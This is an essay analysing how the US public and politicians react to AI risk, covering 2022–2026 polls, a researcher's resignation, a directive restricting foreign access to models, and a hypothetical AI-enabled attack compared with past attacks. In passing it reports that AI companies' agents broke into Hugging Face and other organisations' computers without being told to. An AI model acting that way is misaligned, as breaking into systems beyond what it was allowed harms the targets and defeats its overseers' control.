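Americans had become more concerned about AI before any large AI-enabled attack. The Pew Research Center asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so most of the increase came while people were getting used to the technology.

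Much of the public opposition to AI in 2026 was to data centres. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that three trackers found opinion turning against data centres in February and March. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64% of respondents did not consider it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls both found that at least 71% opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant.

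We can learn little from these answers about how much people fear AI-enabled attacks. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill, while someone terrified of an engineered virus may welcome one that brings jobs to his town. Concerns about data centres and fear of attacks also call for different policies. Blocking a new data centre might slow the development of future models, but it wouldn't stop people from misusing existing ones.

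*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked about the danger more directly. Respondents estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely terrorists were to create autonomous AI weapons and use them against civilians in the next decade or two. A separate question asked how serious such attacks would be, so the survey could distinguish people who thought an attack likely from those who thought it would be terrible. But the survey gave examples such as attacks on nuclear plants and sports arenas, which may have made the danger seem more likely. The corresponding question about cyberattacks didn't say who would carry them out, so a respondent could have been thinking of Russia, a criminal gang or an AI acting by itself.

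### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 142 million views within about a day and a half, according to Axios. Jan Leike, a more senior researcher, made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, and his post got about 1 million.

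Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. By September, anger about data centres had made people readier to think badly of AI companies. The post may also have set off an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whatever the evidence. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, and chance also affects which posts spread, so the large number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

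A view count also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The polls on data centres can't measure Coxon's effect, because Lichtenberg cites them as the state of opinion when Coxon posted. The turn against data centres in February and March came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so neither his post nor the break-in can have caused it. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that recent events had done a lot to make the public and policymakers confront AI's risks. He may be right, but a good way to test this would be to poll people with the same question about AI-enabled attacks before and after each event.

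The change among politicians is easier to see. Axios reported that people in Washington were already rattled by the Hugging Face breach when Coxon resigned. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually emphasises beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, renewed his campaign for an AI "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

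After an attack, a politician who wanted to act within weeks could take up the moratorium, the ban or the kill switch, whether or not it would have prevented the attack. GAO's study led Senator Maggie Hassan to promise an early hearing and possible mandatory testing of models before release. Hassan had requested the study and was due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. Walsh expects people to return to his team's findings after someone uses AI to do something terrible.

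### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, without a catastrophe to prompt it, the US government issued a directive suspending foreign access to two Anthropic models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, calls the release and later removal of Anthropic's most capable models perhaps the most vivid evidence that a single AI incident could now do more damage than before.

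Such a directive can work only on closed models. Restricting access by nationality is also a crude defence against misuse, because it cuts off foreign hospitals and security researchers along with foreign spies but lets a would-be attacker in the United States keep his account. The restriction therefore makes much more sense if the danger comes from other countries than if it comes from individuals, many of whom may be American.

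### The same attack by different attackers

In the scenario below, an AI-enabled attack kills 200 people in an American city. To show how much blame matters, only the attacker changes, while the deaths, the weapon and the help from AI stay the same. The likely responses are inferred from earlier attacks and surveys, none of which involved AI like today's.

If the attacker were one man, people would probably ask how he got the model and why nobody noticed him. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. Less than four weeks later, parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons. In May, the prime minister and the French president launched an agreement with technology companies to remove terrorist material online. After an AI-enabled attack, the equivalent measures would be restrictions on open-weight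 models and closer monitoring of chatbot users. Brobst expects similar demands for surveillance and limits on distributing models, and he wants companies to work with the police to find suspicious accounts before an attack.

No government can collect every copy of an open-weight model, so a buyback like New Zealand's, which took in more than 50,000 guns, would not work. If the model came from a Chinese company, as many open-weight models do, Congress might also treat one man's crime as a reason to ban Chinese AI. Public demand for monitoring might not last. Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, 49% of Americans told the Los Angeles Times that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. When Pew asked the same question in March 1996, 30% agreed.

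An attack by a foreign government would be more likely to bring retaliation and a race for better weapons. When Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915, British newspapers and politicians condemned it as barbaric. Five months later the British army used chlorine itself, at Loos. A country hit by an AI-enabled attack might likewise decide that its own armed forces had been too cautious with AI, and that safety rules it had thought sensible had helped the enemy.

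Public support for retaliation might depend on the weapon. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* that Americans were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with comparable effects. But this difference might shrink after a cyberattack that had visibly killed 200 people. Blaming the wrong attacker would do the most harm if it led the United States into a war. The Iraq war, an earlier case of misplaced blame, killed 4,418 American service members as well as Iraqis, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*.

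If the public blamed a company, people would most likely demand compensation and a requirement that the company get a licence before releasing another model. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine without testing whether it was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal law did not require such a test, so the authorities could prosecute the company only for putting a misleading name on the bottle. The next year Congress required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Reformers had been promoting a stricter drug law since 1933, so they already had a bill when the deaths made it urgent.

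But Congress may protect a company if people see it as another victim. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, it limited the airlines' liability, offered them billions of dollars in aid and set up a fund to compensate victims. The hijackers had used the airlines' planes as weapons, but most people blamed the hijackers rather than the airlines. An AI company whose model helped a terrorist would compare itself with the airlines, while the victims' families would compare it with the medicine maker. The company's case would be much weaker if it had ignored warnings or left out safeguards that its competitors used. If its leaders had ordered the attack, the company could not claim to be a victim, and prosecutors would treat the attack mainly as a crime.

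If nobody knew who was responsible, suspicion would probably fall on people whom the public or the government already distrusted. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people on 11 March 2004, the Spanish government quickly blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, which had been killing people in Spain for decades. The United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. Within two days, police had found evidence against Islamist militants and made their first arrests. The day after those arrests, the governing party lost an election it had expected to win, and many voters thought it had misled them.

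News coverage can add to existing suspicion. Erin Kearns, Allison Betus and Anthony Lemieux studied terrorist attacks in the United States between 2006 and 2015 in *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?* (2019). They found that attacks by Muslims received 357% more coverage than other attacks, after allowing for differences in targets, deaths and arrests. Americans who rely on the news may therefore overestimate how many attacks Muslims carry out, and may be too quick to suspect Muslims when the attacker is unknown.

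After an unexplained AI-enabled attack in the United States, people would probably suspect AI companies as well as China, Russia and jihadists. The companies are unpopular, and their AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. Some people would believe that an AI had acted by itself, and a company that found the real attacker in its records might struggle to convince them otherwise. When Spain's government wrongly blamed ETA for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, police corrected the mistake within days because the bombers had left physical evidence. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own computer might leave much less of it.
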